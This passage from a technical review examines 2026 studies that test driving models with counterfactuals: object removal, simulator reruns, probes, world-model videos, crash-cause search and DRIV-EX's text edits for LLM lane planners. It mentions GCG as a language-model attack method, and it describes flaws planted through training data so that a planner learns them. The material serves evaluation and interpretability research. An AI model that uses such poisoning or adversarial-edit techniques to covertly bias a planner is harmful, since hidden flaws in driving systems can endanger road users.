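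The preprint also has a placeholder, "AD = X, Y m", in place of the deviation for buses, although a table in the appendix gives the actual value. Elsewhere, the text gives 14.6% as the share of top-three objects that stay in the top three, but in the accompanying table this is the share that keep their exact rank.

### Rankings without a noise baseline

Because Alpamayo 1 samples its paths at random, Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds. According to their table, 39.7% of the objects in the top three by AD remained there. Among all objects, 5.7% kept their exact rank, and an object's highest and lowest ranks differed by 4.7 places on average.

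These rankings are unreliable but better than chance. With an average of 14.6 objects per scene, a random order would place a top-three object in the top three of a given other run about 21% of the time, and of both other runs about 4% of the time. An object's highest and lowest ranks would differ by about seven places on average. The benchmark therefore detects something real about the model, but a single run is a poor guide to which object in a scene matters most.

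Panda and colleagues conclude from the unstable ranks that the model's output rarely depends on a single object. Sampling noise could also make the ranks unstable. To separate the two explanations, they would have to run the model again on the unchanged image with a new seed and compute AD between the two results, but they report no such baseline.

The noise could be large. Suppose the model draws 16 paths per image, and their positions at a given moment scatter with a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction. Two independent runs on the same image would give mean positions about 0.44 metres apart, which is close to the average AD for traffic lights. The paper doesn't report the number of paths or their scatter. The noise must be much smaller in some scenes, since a quarter of the car removals shifted the path by 5.4 centimetres or less.

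The strangest result, a tennis racket ranking as the most influential object in one scene, is hard to interpret without a baseline. It was the only racket in the dataset, and the automatic detector that labeled it may have been wrong. Unusual objects can also be expected to rank first sometimes when the ranks are noisy. The 66 objects from rare classes, which include the racket, stop signs and handbags, ranked first in three scenes. If every object had an equal chance of ranking first, they would have done so in four or five.

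Other findings may have a similar explanation. In 70.5% of scenes, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the scene's mean, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 values is usually far above the mean. If the values followed an exponential distribution, with many small shifts and a few large ones, the largest would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, close to the paper's average of 2.43. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, which is about what random shifts would produce.

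Panda and colleagues also found that in about 17% of the removals, the signal passed from the language part of the model to the part that draws the path hardly changed, yet the path moved considerably. They suggest that the removal affected the path through another part of the model. Again, random sampling could have moved the path, and rerunning the model on the unchanged image would show how often that happens.

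### Rendering the same scene twice

A simulator avoids inpainting because it can render the same street with and without an object. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to create sets of images that are identical except for one visual concept. The four concepts are whether an object is present, how many objects there are, where an object is relative to something else, and whether it faces left or right.

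They gave the images to five small vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a model to tell the versions apart. If a probe succeeds at some layer, the information is present there in an easily readable form. Probes could read an object's presence from the middle of the vision network through to the model's last layer. Orientation was not explicitly readable in any of the models, though the layout of the image features sometimes still carried it. All the concepts were harder to read when the object was further away.

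Comparing the probes with the models' answers separates two kinds of error. Theodoridis and colleagues call an error a perceptual failure if the information does not reach the last layer in readable form, and a cognitive failure if it does but the model still answers wrongly. The two need different fixes, such as improving the vision network for perceptual failures and the training on questions for cognitive ones.

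This diagnosis is possible because the known change is the only reason the correct answer differs between the images. But a probe shows only that information is available. A model may encode a pedestrian perfectly and still not use that information when it chooses an action. Testing this would require giving the same image pairs to a model that plans a path and comparing its plans.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) instead describes the change in words. In one question, the car is going straight at 5.86 metres per second, and the model is given the hypothetical that a parked truck in the opposite lane had drifted half a lane towards the centre line. The model must answer whether the car could have kept going without steering, and predict its position at three moments over the next 1.5 seconds. The two answers can be checked against each other, since a "yes" would not fit a path that swerves. This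 tests how well the model reasons about a hypothetical scene, but it may respond differently to a camera image that shows the truck in that position.

### Running the same world again

In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) change the car's own action instead of an object. They test driving world models, networks that generate video of what the camera will see if the car follows a given path. Developers often present these videos as counterfactuals, meaning that they show what would have happened if the driver had acted differently.

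A real drive happens only once, so no recording of the alternative exists. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each of 186 cases three times in CARLA. In one run, the car follows its original path and an event occurs, such as another car emerging from a side street. In another, the same event occurs, but the car speeds up, slows down or stops. In the third, the car makes the same altered movement without the event. The three runs are identical for the first 1.5 seconds and then differ for one second.

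The ground truth is the video from the run with the altered movement and the event. It shows what happens on the road but contains no information about why any model brakes or turns, so it differs from all three meanings of ground truth discussed earlier for action classifiers. A good score would therefore not show that a model's driving decisions have sensible causes.

To score a generated video $\hat Y$, Zhang and colleagues compare it with the true outcome $P$ and with the run without the event, $U$. With $s$ for the average similarity of corresponding frames in the features of a general image network, the recovered fraction is

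$$\text{Rec}(\hat Y) = \frac{\Delta(\hat Y) - \Delta(U)}{\Delta(P) - \Delta(U)}, \qquad \Delta(\hat Y) = s(\hat Y, P) - s(\hat Y, U)$$

A score of 1 means the generated video matches the true outcome, 0 means it matches the world without the event, and 0.5 means it is equally similar to both. Suppose that the similarity between $P$ and $U$ is 0.95, and a generated video has a similarity of 0.90 to $P$ and 0.88 to $U$. Then $\Delta(\hat Y)$ is 0.02, $\Delta(P)$ is 0.05 and $\Delta(U)$ is −0.05, so the recovered fraction is 0.7.

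Two world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, scored 0.38 and 0.31 when they received only the shared history and the new path. Their videos were closer to the world in which nothing happened. The history may contain no sign that a car is about to leave the side street, so these scores don't necessarily reflect a failure of perception. The recording of what happened next shows the car. When Zhang and colleagues copied the visible surfaces from that recording into the new camera position and let the models fill in the rest, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

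The recovered fraction measures whether a similar event occurs, so it should be reported with a score for visual closeness. In a control experiment, Vista's recovered fraction was 0.66 with a single frame copied from the correct recording. It was still 0.62 when the frame came from a different case with a similar event, although the video then showed the wrong street. LPIPS, which measures visual difference, rose from 0.225 to 0.564.

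The other vehicles follow fixed scripts, so the rerun is an exact reference. Zhang and colleagues limit the comparison to about a second because real drivers need roughly that long to react. Over a longer period, a driver who sees the car speeding up might wait in the side street, and the scripted outcome would no longer be correct.

### Removing obstacles in combination

Simulator reruns can also show what a driving model's decision depended on, if the model itself drives in each run. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) uses such reruns to explain crashes. A neural network steers a simulated car along a track with 15 to 19 obstacles and hits one of them. The researchers then remove or move obstacles and rerun the simulation to see if the same crash happens.

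Their example shows why removing one object at a time can mislead. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash without the others, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone changes nothing, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain. A benchmark like Counter-nuScenes would therefore give obstacle 3 a score near zero, even though removing it together with obstacle 1 prevents the crash.

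Yaacov and colleagues call a minimal group that reproduces the crash by itself a sufficient explanation, and a minimal group whose removal changes the outcome a necessary explanation. The outcome changes if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a crash into a different obstacle also counts as a change.

Fifteen obstacles form 32,768 possible groups, and testing each one takes a simulation run. To save runs, the method first tries removing 50 random groups and notes which removals change the outcome. Each obstacle gets a score of $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the smallest successful group that contains it. The method then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes, and puts back any whose removal was unnecessary. On one narrow track with 15 obstacles, this took 161 runs, compared with 442 for a search through all groups in order of size. The saving was sometimes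 small, as on a curved track with 19 obstacles in another simulator, where the two methods took 324 and 340 runs.

Yaacov and colleagues then used these groups to find counterfactuals, which here are slightly altered tracks on which the crash does not occur. They compared their method with random search and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns to predict the outcome from past runs. They gave each method the same number of simulation runs (100, 200, 300 or 400), a control that the driving-image papers lack.

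With 400 runs, both the new method and random search found a valid counterfactual for every crash in the simpler simulator, but their counterfactuals differed in distance from the original track. On the narrow track with 15 obstacles, the average distance was 0.25 for the new method, 0.38 for DeCaF and 0.58 for random search. Yaacov and colleagues averaged only over crashes for which all three methods succeeded, so no method could lower its average by failing on hard cases.

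The budget of 400 runs also limits how minimal the changes can be. The new method uses a third of its runs, about 133, to find the obstacles to move. On the hardest tracks, finding a minimal group took more than 2,000 runs, so the groups it used there were probably often larger than necessary.

### Searching a written scene

*DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching for a change, but in text with a fixed template, which is much easier to control than a photograph. It explains language models that choose a motorway lane from a written description of the traffic. The description gives each vehicle's type, speed and distance, and DRIV-EX may change only these details, for example by lowering a nearby car's speed from 98.21 to 93.21 km/h.

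DRIV-EX is a counterfactual search method, so it finds the change instead of starting from one. As in the fixed-change tests, the researchers know every detail that could have changed and can list exactly which ones did. There is no reconstruction error, so they don't have to decide whether a faint mark on a building counts as a difference.

DRIV-EX uses the planner's gradients to search for word changes that would produce the target decision. Following the gradients alone tends to produce nonsense, the textual equivalent of an adversarial example, so DRIV-EX uses the result only as a guide. A second language model, trained on traffic descriptions, rewrites the scene word by word, favoring words close to both the guide and the original text.

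Cardiel and colleagues report the flip rate but rank methods by a stricter success rate. To succeed, a new text must switch the decision, fit the template with values in a realistic range, and score at least 0.95 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. These are some of the results:

| Method | Planner | Flip rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAB | Llama3 | 100% | 33.3% |
| GCG | Llama3 | 98.7% | 58.7% |
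| DRIV-EX | Llama3 | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| GCG | Mistral | 98.0% | 20.4% |
| DRIV-EX | Mistral | 83.7% | 69.4% |

For each planner in this table, the method with the lowest flip rate has the highest success rate. GCG, originally a method for attacking language models, nearly always flips the decision but often breaks the template. On Llama3, the top method beats GCG by only two scenes out of 75, and Cardiel and colleagues tuned the methods on those same scenes. The lead on Mistral is much larger, but that test has only 49 scenes, most of which are also in the Llama3 set.

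The DRIV-EX study planted flaws in a planner and, unlike the OCTET study by Zemni and colleagues, checked that the planner had learned them. In one version of the training data, every vehicle that moved right was a truck and every vehicle that moved left was a car. The resulting planner had an F1 of 0.95 on data with this pattern, 0.59 on ordinary data and 0.26 on data with the pattern reversed. DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 89.5% of 19 successful cases, and other details only 8.0% of the time.

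A subtler flaw linked the decision to the last digit of other vehicles' speeds. DRIV-EX changed these digits 52.9% of the time, and in 34.0% of cases the new digit matched the planted rule. About 64% of the changed digits fit the rule, compared with about a third expected from random changes. A person reading a single explanation could easily miss this pattern, but a program can detect it by counting the changes over many scenes.

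In a planner without planted flaws, sideways speed was the detail that changed most often. Making it more strongly rightward caused the planner to move right, even into a collision. Cardiel and colleagues call this a bias. A vehicle already drifting right is usually changing lanes, so sideways speed is a reasonable cue for predicting a driver's behavior, but using it to decide what a car should do is dangerous. Retraining without any sideways motion data reduced collisions only from 753 to 736 in about 24,000 scenes.

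The written format also allows a direct test of whether each change was needed. After a search, Cardiel and colleagues can restore the changed details in every combination and run the planner again on each. There are 2.8 groups of changes on average, so this takes about seven combinations. It raised the success rate on Llama3 from 61.3% to 65.3%. Restoring one change without disturbing the rest is much harder in an image.

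A controlled input can still describe an impossible scene. The template includes the vehicle's positions over the previous two seconds, which DRIV-EX cannot change. If DRIV-EX raises the sideways speed to 4 km/h, the text may describe a vehicle that is moving quickly to the right but has been driving straight. The template check would accept this because each value is realistic by itself.
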